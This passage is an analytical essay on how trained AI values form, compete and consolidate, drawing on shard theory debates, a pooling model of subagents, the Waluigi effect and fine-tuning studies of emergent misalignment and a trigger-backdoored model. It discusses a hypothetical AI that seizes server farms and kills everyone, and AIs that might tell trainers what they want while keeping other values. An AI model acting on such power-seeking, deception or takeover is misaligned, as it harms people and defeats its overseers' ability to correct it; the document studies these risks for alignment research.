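Whether learning works like this depends on path dependence, which is how much a trained network reflects the order and chance events of its training. According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, early interventions can strongly affect the finished model if path dependence is high, because a feature that forms early can make a later one with the same function unnecessary. If path dependence is low, what happens early in training has little effect on the final model, and laboratories with slightly different procedures should get similar models.

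An urn of balls illustrates high path dependence. Suppose it starts with one ball for diamonds and one for shiny objects in general. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same kind, and repeats this many times. Each draw represents an occasion when one value controls the AI's behavior and the resulting reward strengthens that value. The share of diamond balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws influence it most. If the urn instead starts with eleven diamond balls and one shiny-object ball, the expected final share of diamond balls is 11/12.

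Both kinds of ball survive in this urn, and the early draws fix the balance between them. But if each shiny ball drawn adds two more shiny balls, while each diamond ball drawn still adds only one more diamond ball, the shiny share approaches 100% however many diamond balls there were at the start. An early lead can therefore preserve a balance if later training reinforces the values equally, but it can't make up for a permanent disadvantage. If Turner is right that power helps with most tasks, many values other than power would have this disadvantage.

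In the urn, a reward strengthens only the value that was in control. A commenter on Turner's story questioned this assumption. A single step of gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, strengthens every input to a neuron that would have contributed to the desired result. It is unclear why this would build up one successful value instead of promoting all the relevant ones. The commenter thinks very large networks perform well because they hedge across many hypotheses, much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner does.

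The same commenter suspected that training history matters less as networks grow. In a very large network, each update changes the weights so little that its effect is nearly linear. Linear effects add up to the same total in any order, so the order of training would make little difference. But the commenter added that developers usually train larger networks on more data, and the extra updates could move the weights further and leave the overall path dependence about the same.

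The commenter also suggested a mechanism that would support Turner's argument. Successful parts of a network might take over pieces of unsuccessful ones, which would let them learn faster and take over still more. But it seemed "too good to be true" to the commenter that gradient descent would depart from ideal Bayesian learning in exactly the ways that alignment needs.

Turner answered that nothing fails just because it seems too good to be true, and that some people seem to learn in these convenient ways. He also stressed that his AI learns only from what it tries. An AI that already walks towards diamonds will mostly get more experience of doing so, so its current values affect what it learns and, in turn, its later values. A reader of the essay on path dependence expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. The feedback arises by default in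 reinforcement learning, but not when a network learns to predict a fixed body of text.

Turner cites experiments in which neural networks learned the examples in a dataset in much the same order, even when their architectures differed. This held on several standard image benchmarks and one text benchmark. The researchers found no real dataset where it failed, though they could construct artificial ones. The result suggests that developers could predict which values form early by studying smaller models, but it doesn't show that those values survive later training.

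### Values as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when the parts of a network benefit from acting together and how small changes affect them. It represents each part, or subagent, as a probability distribution over possible outcomes, such as the next word a language model might produce. A subagent favours the outcomes it gives high probability, so one that likes cats expects to be stroking a cat. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, which language models also learn to maximize on their training text.

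The subagents combine by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the subagents' distributions, the weights β₁ to βₙ add up to 1, and Z scales the results so that the probabilities also add up to 1. Since the formula multiplies probabilities, one subagent can make an outcome very unlikely by giving it a very low probability. The last step of most neural networks, which adds up scores and turns the totals into probabilities, can be read this way.

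A subagent gains from the pool if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the pool's probabilities than when they follow its own:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) · log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) · log Pᵢ(o) > 0

For an example with numbers, suppose the system can spend the day in the hills, where there are both dogs and diamonds, or at home with the dog, or down a mine. With equal weights, the pool looks like this:

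| | Hills | Home | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-value | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Diamond-value | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Plain average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The dog-value and the diamond-value each have an expected utility of about −0.36 under their own distribution and −0.32 under the pool. Both gain because the pool makes their shared favourite more likely. Under the plain average, each drops to about −0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Averaging works like picking a dictator at random, which hurts a member whenever someone with opposed preferences is picked.

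They also prove that unanimous gain is impossible when there are only two outcomes. Suppose one subagent gives the hills a probability of 70%, the other gives them 90%, and the only alternative is to stay at home. The pool's probability must lie between the two. Both subagents prefer the hills and want that probability to be as high as possible, so the one that started at 90% loses. If the subagents instead favour opposite outcomes, the pool moves each away from the outcome it favours. With three or more outcomes, each can give up something it likes moderately in return for more of something they both like a lot, such as the hills.

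Training could change the weights as well as the distributions. In this example, the diamond-value gains from the pool only while the dog-value has less than about two thirds of the weight. If training raised the dog-value's weight from 50% to 60%, both values would still gain, but at 70% the diamond-value would do better with its own distribution than with the pool.

Lee and colleagues prove a property they call openness, which means that if a network's distribution is a pool in which every member strictly gains, then every distribution close enough to it is also such a pool. A small update therefore needn't end mutual benefit. But the proof works by adjusting the members to fit the new distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that the original members still gain, or that training would adjust them in the required way. The theorem also gives no general figure for how small the change must be,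 and thousands of small updates can add up to a large one.

Some of their other results limit what the framework can show about real values. Any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents, so a split is not evidence that a network contains separate parties. A subagent can gain from a pool while the smaller subagents inside it lose. Some sets of subagents are so incompatible that no positive weights would benefit them all.

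### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues use the framework to explain the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to have a good trait reportedly makes it easier to provoke into the opposite. They call the helpful persona Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after the Nintendo characters. In their model, if training gives Luigi more weight but keeps the overall distribution almost unchanged, personas opposed to Luigi must also gain weight unless those that agree with it lose enough to offset the increase.

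Suppose Luigi and Waluigi are exact opposites of equal size, and training adds 0.10 to Luigi's weight. If the model's log-probabilities are allowed to change by at most 0.04 times that size, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.06. Because the weights must add up to 1, the weight of a third persona with no preferences would have to fall by at least 0.16.

The theorem relies heavily on the limit on change. If the model could change by 0.10 instead of 0.04, Waluigi's weight wouldn't have to rise at all. Developers often restrict how far fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can move a model. But they also want it to become more helpful, so they may not keep it close enough to its old behaviour for the theorem to apply.

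Another theorem compares two ways of making bad outcomes less likely while changing the model only slightly. Trainers could just strengthen Luigi, or they could first elicit Waluigi and then suppress it. The second method reduces the probability of bad outcomes more for the same amount of change, at least to a first approximation that counts only effects proportional to the size of the change. Roughly speaking, eliciting Waluigi gives trainers another direction in which to change the model.

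But the calculation covers a single moment, with the preceding text held fixed. Suppressing a persona in the contexts where trainers elicited it may not suppress it in others. The framework also doesn't explain how values would trade influence across situations or punish one another for breaking a deal. Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and warn that their personas may not correspond to any identifiable part of a real model.

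Their test for mutual benefit is also much stricter than the one that matters in bargaining. It compares the pool with what a member would get if its own distribution governed everything, rather than with what it would get without a deal. In a dry week, the dog-value would get 40 units of care if it controlled all twenty hours, so the deal that gives it 30 fails their test, even though it would get only 10 without a deal. And because the pool's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, even a pool that benefits every member has merged their values within that situation. The framework therefore fits a harmonious merger better than a lasting compromise.

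### Models trained on one bad habit

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code, without disclosing the flaws, made it misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some explain it as the model adopting a different persona. If the model's values had been a compromise, a small amount of training would have upset it and made one set of values dominant in nearly every context.

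If so, the model should take much the same position each time it answers the same question. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) with 175 short questions. They chose questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obviously better answer, so that a model would have little reason to vary its position out of confusion or indifference. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the answers, separating any two that no single agent could sincerely hold together.

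The researchers scored each question by the entropy of these groups:

H = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Twenty compatible answers score 0, a split of 19 to 1 scores about 0.20, and an even split between two positions scores about 0.69. The sorting held up when they shuffled the answers, used a smaller judge and tried artificial sets of answers with a known grouping.

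The test models were all fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1. One learned to write insecure code, one to follow the literal wording of its instructions without doing the task, and one to give harmless-looking answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Others learned to give crude answers about defecation or to answer economics questions with a left-wing or right-wing slant. Their average scores were between 0.10 and 0.85 higher than GPT-4.1's. An increase of 0.85 multiplies the effective number of positions per question by about 2.3. When asked 20 times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 always took the same position, while the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities.

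These results count against the idea that a single new set of values controlled the answers. They don't clearly show a new contextual value either, because the question was the same every time and only the random choice of words differed. A shard theorist could reply that two values were almost equally strong, and that the first few words happened to activate one of them. To test this, researchers could fix the opening words of an answer and see whether the contradictions disappear.

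General damage from fine-tuning could also explain the incoherence. On a standard school mathematics test, the model that exploited its instructions lost 20 points and the insecure-code model lost 16, and these two were also the most incoherent. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the results. Most of the other fine-tuned models lost no mathematical ability but still contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1 did.

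The Hitler model comes closest to having a new value tied to a context. Betley and colleagues made a version whose training data contained the Hitler answers only where a trigger appeared, and mostly ordinary answers elsewhere. Graham and colleagues trained a model on the same data, and it still confused its own identity with the user's when the trigger was present. The version without a trigger was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" Training seems to have added a strong association with Hitler, which the trigger could switch on, but not a coherent character with at least some consistent aims of its own, which a party to a bargain would need.

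Graham and colleagues also tried to make the models more coherent. Adding longer reasoning to the training answers helped somewhat, lowering the scores by 0.27 for the insecure-code model, 0.16 for the Hitler model and 0.33 for the model that exploited its instructions, but all three remained much less coherent than normal. Rewriting the economics answers in the tone of an AI assistant made no clear difference. Mixing ordinary data into the economics training restored coherence to the level of the original model, but the researchers ran only a few trials and don't consider the result conclusive.

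The mixed data may have preserved the original balance by continuing to reward the model's ordinary behaviour while it learned the slant. But a coherent model may have learned nothing new, may now slant all its answers, or may slant them only when someone asks about economics. The coherence score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and the last is the only one in which training would have added a contextual value and left the others in place.

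Mixing in ordinary data from the start also differs from restoring a balance after narrow training has upset it. To study restoration, researchers would have to train the bad habit first, return to ordinary data, and then measure how many new examples of the habit it took to bring it back. If a handful were enough, the ordinary training would have suppressed the habit without removing it. There is some reason to expect traces to remain, since Graham and colleagues cite work by Minder and others showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves easily recoverable signs of its training data in a model's internal activity.

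## Which values get a say when the system reflects on itself?

Training changes an AI's values whether or not the AI understands what is happening. A more capable AI could also change them deliberately, after working out what its values are and how they affect its decisions. Alignment researchers call this kind of reasoning reflection. A value that is inactive during reflection could permanently lose its influence, which is a more serious loss than the train fare lost when the value for company was inactive in the juice shop.

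### How the diamond AI comes to know itself

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI learns about itself as a side effect of its training in prediction. For example, if it has decided to open a door, it can use that decision to better predict what it will see next. Turner suggests that self-knowledge might come earlier if trainers also had the AI predict some of its own future internal activity. The AI soon notices that how it makes decisions changes after rewards, and it learns roughly which values influenced which decisions.

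The process then speeds up, because understanding itself helps the AI act on nearly all of its values. These values therefore all support plans such as reading alignment theory, monitoring important internal signals, and recording how its choices vary with its situation. If the developers have kept alignment material out of its training data, the AI in the story obtains it anyway, and Turner adds that it might read his post.

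Turner's AI uses this knowledge to guard its values against drift while it takes over the world's server farms and kills everyone. Turner allows this in the story because he is asking whether simple training could make an AI produce diamonds at all, and he leaves out human values to keep the problem manageable. With no rivals left, the AI can take its time experimenting on itself.

By the time of the values handshake, its main values are these:

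| Value | When it is active |
|---|---|
| Acquiring diamonds | In most situations |
| Being near diamonds | When it can easily bring diamonds close |
| Seeing diamonds | When diamonds are nearby |
| Producing diamonds | When materials and technology are at hand |
| Power | In most situations, especially when it could gain options or a better chance of survival |
| Reward | Where reward used to be easy to get |
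| Playing games | When a video game is nearby |
| Winning games | During a game |
| Human approval | Near humans, in the original training setting |

### A hundred distant diamonds

Some of these values interfere with each other. Suppose the AI is near some diamonds, which activates its value for seeing them, so it goes to look and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more diamonds elsewhere. It could have acquired the distant diamonds first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Changing the order is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The value for acquiring diamonds gains 100 of them, and the value for seeing diamonds loses nothing except perhaps a short wait.

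In Turner's story, the AI removes such conflicts by rewriting itself to follow one coherent policy everywhere, and it ends up with a "reflectively stable, globally activated utility function". Turner thus concedes the main point to people who expect consolidation, because a single function that applies in every situation leaves no separate values to activate in different ones. The function can still give weight to several things, but Turner expects the more aggressive diamond-values to dominate it because the rewards strengthened them most.

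The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one at the end. To stop missing distant diamonds, the AI only needs a rule to deal with expiring opportunities first. It doesn't have to decide how many minutes of looking one diamond is worth, because the nearby diamonds will still be there later. If they were about to disappear too, one of the two values would have to lose something, and the AI would need an exchange rate or some other bargain to decide which.

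The handshake also leaves some values out. Turner describes it as an agreement among the values "which are activated at the time of the handshake", and the new policy serves the AI's "most powerful and reflective subshards", a subshard being one part of a larger value. The value for human approval is active only near humans in the original training setting, and no humans are left in the story. Turner also doesn't include approval in his examples of what the final function covers. He does include victories in games, although the value for winning is active mainly during a game, so he presumably thinks some values can take part when the AI merely thinks about the things they concern.

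A value that was recently strong could also lose its influence during reflection. Turner leaves open what happens if an AI that thought of itself as a robot learns that it is running on many machines in a server farm. Its value for being near diamonds was based on having a single body in a single place. If the AI no longer thinks of itself as being anywhere in particular, that value might not activate when the AI decides which values to keep.

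### By-products of learning to think

Nate Soares's objection to the story concerns training, well before the system reflects on itself. If training were only about diamonds, he argued, it would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To get an AI that can think, trainers must put it in situations that require thinking. The rewards then also strengthen whatever internal goals help it think, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Even the diamond training could produce several values that only roughly match the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being close to diamonds.

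Soares thinks these by-products will make the plan fail once the AI becomes smart and starts to reflect. What its values become depends heavily on how it resolves the conflicts among them. Most people, for instance, care about others too much to murder a hundred thousand of them one after another, yet a person can kill that many with a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices the inconsistency might conclude that they should care just as much about people they can't see, or that killing people face to face should trouble them no more than killing them at a distance. Either conclusion removes the inconsistency, and the person's original values don't settle which one they will reach.

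Soares also describes a person who really enjoys attacking an outgroup, such as the supporters of a rival political party, but feels slightly uneasy about it. He says that the enjoyment being stronger doesn't show that it will survive reflection. By the same reasoning, a diamond-value that controlled most of an AI's behaviour during training might not survive the AI's reflection. He finds nothing in Turner's account of reflection to rule this out, beyond the claim that the AI would come to know it had several values. He expects such an AI to fill the universe with something other than diamond.

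Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether people are a counterexample. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and produced by-products such as curiosity, sexual desire and concern for children's safety. One participant asked whether greater intelligence and power would therefore make people stop having children. Another thought there was a substantial chance they eventually would, since people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and contraception, consumption and pets already displace some childbearing. The first replied that many people with access to contraception and education still want large families for their own sake. So far, the by-products seem to have displaced much of the original aim of leaving descendants without eliminating it. But birth rates reflect the choices of many people, and the question about the AI is what a single mind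 would keep after examining itself.

### What Turner answered

Turner agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways, but he saw a simple reason to expect a strong diamond-value to survive it. An AI that decides mainly by whether a plan leads to more diamonds would reject a utility function it expected to produce none. He called this argument pretty strong, though he wanted more serious work on the question, such as "a mathematical theory of value coalitions".

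He was less troubled than Soares by the by-products. It seemed fine to him if the AI also valued understanding the world. He asked why liking to be near diamonds should replace valuing diamonds when the AI could do both. Getting the right diamond-value to form was one of his main worries, but he thought fairly simple changes to training would plausibly solve it.

Turner's argument about voting down bad plans applies to any strong value. If training had made a liking for glittering things stronger than the diamond-value, the AI would reject any utility function that led to a universe without glitter. The argument gives a reason to expect every strong and active value to keep some influence over the outcome, but doesn't show which values will be strong or how much influence each will keep. An AI could therefore produce some diamonds and still spend most of its resources on by-products. Turner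 could accept that outcome, since he never claimed to be building a diamond maximizer. Soares had in mind the older problem of designing an AI that would definitely optimize for one simple thing.

On the outgroup example, Turner thought a value's strength was still some evidence that people would endorse it on reflection, because they are more likely to endorse things they often enjoy, though there are exceptions. But he agreed that strength in one situation isn't enough. To last, a value also has to be active in many situations, including reflection, and it can be removed if other strong values that are active during reflection oppose it.

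Some invented numbers show how a loud value can lose. Suppose a person asks whether to give up attacking the outgroup, and the values active at that moment decide by a vote:

| When the question comes up | Enjoyment of attacks | Niceness | Empathy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of an argument | 10 | 1 | 0 | Keep attacking, 10 to 1 |
| An hour later | 6 | 3 | 2 | Keep attacking, 6 to 5 |
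| The next morning | 2 | 3 | 2 | Give it up, 5 to 2 |

People probably do most of their reflecting in calm moments, so the enjoyment is likely to lose even though it is the strongest value in the table. This fits Turner's explanation, but it also partly supports Soares, because the same person with the same values reaches opposite conclusions at different times of day. If the person could permanently edit their own mind, the result would depend heavily on when they first thought of doing so.

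Turner distinguishes two ways in which values can conflict. A value for making diamonds and a value for making staples compete for materials and energy, but neither gives the AI a reason to dislike what the other leads it to produce. They can divide the resources and trade. If one kind of comet is better for making staples and another for making diamonds, both values do better by specializing. Enjoyment of attacks and niceness conflict more directly, because the attacks that satisfy the enjoyment are bad by the standard of niceness. If two values were exact opposites, every gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, and no trade could help both. Turner expects the weaker and less reflective value to be at risk in such a conflict.

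Many real conflicts fall between these extremes. The person who enjoys attacking an outgroup might get some of the same pleasure from watching a rival football team lose, without giving up much of their niceness. Turner was unsure how such conflicts would end. He wrote that it might go "some other way" and that Soares's objection still worried him.

If the distinction is right, a compromise could include many values that only compete for resources, but would tend to exclude those that strong values directly oppose. In the diamond story, human approval is poorly placed to be included because it is weak and active in few situations, and because humans would strongly disapprove of most of what the AI does to gain power.

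### The values that do the reasoning

One commenter on Soares's objection thought the result would mostly reflect the one value, or the very few, most closely tied to the reasoning that does the reflecting, rather than a weighting of all the AI's values in a utility function. Many people, for example, want ice cream when they see it, but hardly anyone believes that eating it is morally valuable in itself. When they reflect, they treat the urge as a fact about themselves that they have to plan around.

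The commenter expected values for doing science or seeking power to have this privileged position in an AI, because they would be tied to the planning machinery that starts the reflection. Many of the safety properties that developers add would be more like the urge for ice cream, relatively weak and attached to the outside of the main reasoning.

Suppose an AI's values have these strengths, which are again invented:

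| Value | Average strength in training tasks | Strength during reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 8 | 1 |
| Power | 4 | 6 |
| Games | 2 | 0 |

If the final weights matched the values' strength in training, diamonds would get 57% of the weight, power 29% and games 14%. If they matched the values' strength during reflection, power would get 86%, diamonds 14% and games nothing. On the commenter's view, the result would be close to the second split, or even more skewed toward power, so someone who had watched the AI in training would wrongly expect it to end up caring mostly about diamonds.

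Turner could accept much of this reasoning, since his handshake includes only values that are active at the time, but he would dispute the numbers. Because training strengthens the diamond-value in every task, he expects the AI's planning to develop as part of that value, and he predicts a final function that weights diamonds heavily. Soares would trust neither column, because he thinks the result depends on both the strength of the AI's values and how it resolves conflicts between them.

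Part of the disagreement is about the structure of a trained network, and researchers could in principle investigate it by checking which values influence the network's long-range planning. Another reader of the story described how the diamond-value might lose its influence over planning. A value that specializes in mazes might plan a route through one better than the diamond-value does. Rewards could then make the diamond-value less and less active at the start of a maze until it was no longer active there at all. The reader couldn't see what would prevent this. One of Turner's open questions is how to connect the diamond-value to the AI's model of itself and thereby stop other values from removing it, so he didn't assume that the connection would form without help.

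Another writer on the forum gives the older values more protection. Suppose a mind considers adopting a new value that would improve its reasoning, such as a general moral principle. It compares the principle with what its existing values favour. Whenever they conflict, it can change the principle, restrict it to other situations or reject it. The mind adopts the new value on the condition that it doesn't conflict too strongly with the older ones. The writer sees moral philosophy as essentially this kind of negotiation between old and new values, and thinks none of the motives behind it are unique to people.

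If reflection works like this, the values behind abstract reasoning can gain influence only in ways that the other values allow. The older values must be active when the mind makes the comparison, but imagined cases might be enough to activate them. Philosophers rely on this when they test a principle by asking whether it would permit someone to push a stranger in front of a train. An AI that considered a wide range of such cases would activate more of its values than one that reasoned only from general principles.

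Reflection might also favour reward as a value. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later discussion of AIs that reason in steps, includes the argument that people and current systems usually don't pursue reward itself partly because their intelligence is limited. A smarter network might form an accurate concept of reward and start to aim at it. An AI that examines its own training will think about reward a lot, so even a weak value for reward could be active when it reflects on its values. According to the same argument, shard theory leaves room for a system to become a maximizer of whichever goal or goals "won a complex competition". The theory is therefore seen as useful for describing current networks but much less useful for aligning future ones, because greater intelligence may break its assumptions.

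### Could trainers teach an AI how to reflect?

Another commenter on Soares's objection treated reflection as a context like any other. Trainers could set up situations that make the AI examine its values, and reward it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. The diamond-value should then become active during reflection for the same reason that it became active in mazes. On this view, the only open question is how much the training in mazes already carries over to reflection. Trainers may not need to do anything more if it carries over well, and otherwise they can reward the right kind of reflection directly. This would raise the 1 for diamonds in the last column of the table of invented strengths.

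On this view, reward will shape the outcome of reflection as it shapes other behaviour. The commenter added that an AI would reflect to some extent during ordinary training anyway, and that the values involved would steer it towards experiences that strengthened them further. That feedback could help the trainers if the AI already valued diamonds, but could make a desire for power harder to remove if that had formed first.

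Turner's story gives a reason to doubt the method would work on an advanced AI. He argues that the earliest training is "honest" because the AI doesn't yet know it is being trained, so it can't behave well just to keep its values from being changed. Its responses to diamonds therefore reveal what influences it. But by the time his AI can reflect in any depth, it also understands its training process. If trainers rewarded it for concluding it wanted diamonds, it could learn to report that conclusion while keeping other values. Trainers could start earlier, with an AI that reflects only in simple ways, but they would have to hope that what it learned still applied once it could rewrite itself.

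Someone else in the discussion proposed finding out by experiment. Researchers would train a million AIs with slightly different rewards, see which ones came closest to really valuing diamonds, and use the results to design the next batch. They would also try to make AIs value several things at once, such as diamonds, bananas and chairs, and practise deleting individual values or holding them fixed while they trained the rest. The same person warned that the AIs that seemed better might only be "better liars". To tell the difference, researchers would need reliable ways of reading an AI's values from its internal workings.

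## Would reflection replace the compromise with a simpler goal?

People sometimes change after hearing an argument. Someone who has given to local charities since childhood may read about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever most improves everyone's welfare, and start sending the money abroad. If reflection were just another round of bargaining, old and strong values should usually win. One forum writer points out that a utilitarian value formed last week should lose a vote against such an old habit.

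A shard theorist could reply that the argument activated an older value, such as concern for suffering. Critics of the bargaining model think instead that the person now sees local giving as one way of helping people and no longer values it separately, so there is nothing to bargain over. On this view, a reflecting mind tries to explain its values as well as balance them, and a value can lose its influence once explained.

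### From a noise in the forest to a single goal

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis describes such a process in detail. His post *Value Formation* presents a toy model of an agent that begins as a bundle of heuristics and becomes a superintelligent optimizer. When Turner asked for concrete cases, Ruthenis used a person camping in an unfamiliar forest:

1. The person hears crunching at night and becomes alert without knowing why.
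2. An animal then attacks, so the person puts the urge into words: beware of sounds like that at night. They can now teach the rule to a child, or avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall.
3. They ask what the rule is for, and decide that they want to avoid being ambushed. This goal suggests other precautions, such as watching for movement in the grass.
4. They have similar goals, such as fleeing from fights they can't win and living where there is plenty of prey. All of these help them to avoid death.
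5. They combine avoiding death with making their family happy and gathering resources for the tribe, and conclude that human prosperity matters.

Ruthenis expects the process to continue until one global goal covers everything. The goal needn't be simple, because some values can't be summarized together. An agent that valued diamonds and ice cream would decide how much of one to trade for the other and then maximize a weighted sum of the two.

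In the process, the person starts to override their original urges. In a forest with no predators, the noise still frightens them, but they dismiss the fear because they know they are safe. Ruthenis thinks an AI might likewise override its value for human welfare if it found a clever combination of its values that seemed to make more sense.

He doesn't think contextual values would seek this outcome, but he expects training to produce it, because an agent with a general goal can work out what to do in a new environment, where habits learned in the old one may fail. Training can't make its own target the agent's goal if the agent has no concept of that target, just as evolution couldn't make genetic fitness the goal of Stone Age people, who had no concept of it. Training might instead produce an agent that treats its urges as clues to what it was trained for.

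### A simpler value that covers the old ones

Richard Ngo describes a similar change in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it starts to represent them as special cases of a simpler, broader value, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Scientists weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit to the data, and Ngo thinks agents likewise weigh a new value's simplicity against what he calls conservatism, meaning how well it preserves their existing values and goals.

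A moral example shows how this differs from bargaining. Suppose someone tells friends the truth when asked, keeps promises, and comforts people who are upset. A nervous friend asks them whether a dull novel is any good.

A compromise between honesty and kindness might be to tell the truth tomorrow and start with the best chapter. Under Ruthenis's account, the person instead asks what each habit is for. They might decide that honesty lets friends rely on them and that comfort spares friends needless pain. Both habits then look like ways of making friends' lives go well, and on further reflection the person extends this goal to everyone. They would then choose between criticism and praise by estimating which would do more good.

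In Ngo's account, the person notices that promoting welfare covers all three habits and also settles questions the habits leave open, such as whether keeping quiet counts as lying. They adopt welfare as their basic value because it is simpler and better defined. They now value honesty only for its results, so they will lie about the novel if praise would do more good. Ngo uses this example to argue that discussions of shard theory overlook how negotiations among contextual values might lead to coalitions "which give some shards almost no power".

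The result depends on how conservative the person is. They could adopt a broader value that still includes honesty, such as treating everyone as they treat their friends. Ngo expects early general AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains, which makes simplifying less necessary. He also notes that people systematize their morals far more than their taste in food. His account therefore doesn't imply that one value will absorb all the others.

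### Why replace the originals?

Ruthenis later moved away from his own model. In the discussion of Ngo's post, he asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W just because W explains all three. It could instead use W as a shortcut and keep checking that W still served the original values.

He now thinks agents mostly translate their values into broader terms. To value a broad state of the world, an agent averages over the details that matter to it:

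value of broad state = Σ P(detail | broad state) · value of detail

Someone who cares only about Alice and Bob might still devote their career to economic growth. If they value each of the two having a job at 10, and each has an 80% chance of a job in a growing economy and a 50% chance in a recession, then growth is worth 16 to them and a recession 10. But they would oppose growth if they learned that it would put Alice and Bob out of work. Ruthenis thinks that people who reason in broad terms for long enough can forget what the broad aim was for, but that an ideal agent never would.

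Ngo answered that a broader concept often changes the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague, partly theological idea that animals suit their surroundings, and the theory of evolution changed what they meant by it. Similarly, someone who keeps their old moral rules may have no answer when the rules conflict or when it is unclear what counts as lying. Ngo thinks a highly capable mind would notice such gaps and try to fill them.

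Another commenter asked why the mind wouldn't follow whichever value felt stronger at the time, as people often do. Contextual values work this way by default, and it always produces a decision. But it doesn't prevent the losses that motivated the bargain, such as the diamonds missed while daydreaming about dogs. Those losses give a system some reason to settle conflicts, though it could do so by making individual exceptions to its rules, without adopting a broader value.

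### Turner's reply to Ruthenis

Turner thought Ruthenis raised real questions, but he disputed the last steps of the process. He saw no reason for contextual values to lose control to a general planner, since he thought planning machinery probably developed under their control. He also thought Ruthenis relied too much on what kind of agent would suit the training process, which doesn't show that the updates would produce one.

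Turner saw utility as a tool, a "contextual yardstick" for making trade-offs, such as between chances to eat ice cream and chances to produce diamonds. He accepted that how contextual values generalize is an open question, but he expected broad ones, such as wanting to make people happy, to carry over to new environments without a single overarching goal.

Ruthenis replied that a very capable agent could find extremely good plans with little effort, so it might behave much like a maximizer even if it stopped at the first acceptable plan. Limiting what it wanted might not help either, because an agent that wanted only 1,000 ice creams could still devote itself to making sure it got them, or to keeping them as long as possible.

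Whether the yardstick amounts to consolidation depends on whether it changes with context. If an AI would give up three ice creams for a diamond in a kitchen but ten in a mine, with everything else the same, its contextual values still affect the trade. If it uses one standard in both places, it has a utility function, even if it thinks of that function as a tool.

### A faithful summary may not be simple

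A defender of shard theory raised a different difficulty in a discussion of utility functions. Researchers might soon be able to derive something like a utility function from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model would minimize this function whenever it computed an output. But the function would probably be about as complicated as the model's weights. It would also describe the network's internal activity rather than goals in the world, and change whenever the model learned.

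Human values might be equally hard to summarize. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) describes them as spread through the mind, with no single concept, plan or part of the brain containing a whole value. In one example, someone meets a friend from long ago and feels some warmth, but it may fade quickly because their old ways of spending time together have become unfamiliar. A system that summarized friendship as a liking for certain people would keep the warmth but lose most of the rest, such as familiar ways of spending time together. According to the essay, however, a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from its other machinery.

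So a system might not be able to merge its values into a goal that is both simple and faithful to them. A merged function that preserved everything the values favoured might be no simpler than the values were. If the function left something out, the values it neglected would give the system a reason to oppose adopting it, provided that those values were active and the system foresaw the loss.

### Is simplicity just another party?

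Ruthenis objected that a preference for simplicity would have to be strong enough to overcome the values it simplified. "The simplest values are no values, after all," he wrote, so something must stop the process before it removes every value. Simplicity therefore looks like one more value in the compromise, partly satisfied but outweighed when simplifying would sacrifice too much of the other values.

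Such a party could still do well by starting with changes that do the others little harm. Ruthenis gives the example of a value that other values always outvote. Deleting it saves computation and doesn't change what the agent does, provided the agent has correctly forecast the situations it will meet. In a situation it didn't expect, the deleted value might have won.

Ngo describes how simplification can also accelerate. Suppose an agent has ten values, each of which takes ten pages to describe. Dropping one shortens the full description by a tenth. If a broader value that also takes ten pages replaces nine of them, the description shrinks from 100 pages to 20, and dropping the tenth value would now shorten it by half. The preference for simplicity then weighs more heavily against that value, even though the value is no weaker than before.

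People differ in how much they systematize, which also suggests that the preference is one influence among several. A commenter on Ngo's post quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories about disgusting acts that harmed nobody. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily justified their judgements, while working-class adults nearby often found it strange that he asked for reasons. For one story, the students were the only one of twelve groups in which a majority, 73%, tolerated the act. They were as likely as the other groups to say that such acts bothered them, so they still felt disgust but judged the act by their principle about harm.

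In an AI, though, some pressure towards simplicity would come from outside any bargain between its values. Ngo points out that standard training already favours simple solutions, and that developers often strengthen this with weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at each update. If each update shrinks them by 0.01%, weights that nothing reinforces will fall to about 37% of their original size after 10,000 updates. A value that was inactive throughout could weaken a great deal even if no bargain went against it, unless the network used the same weights for something else. Developers might add further pressure by rewarding an AI for explaining its intentions accurately, since simple intentions are easier to explain.

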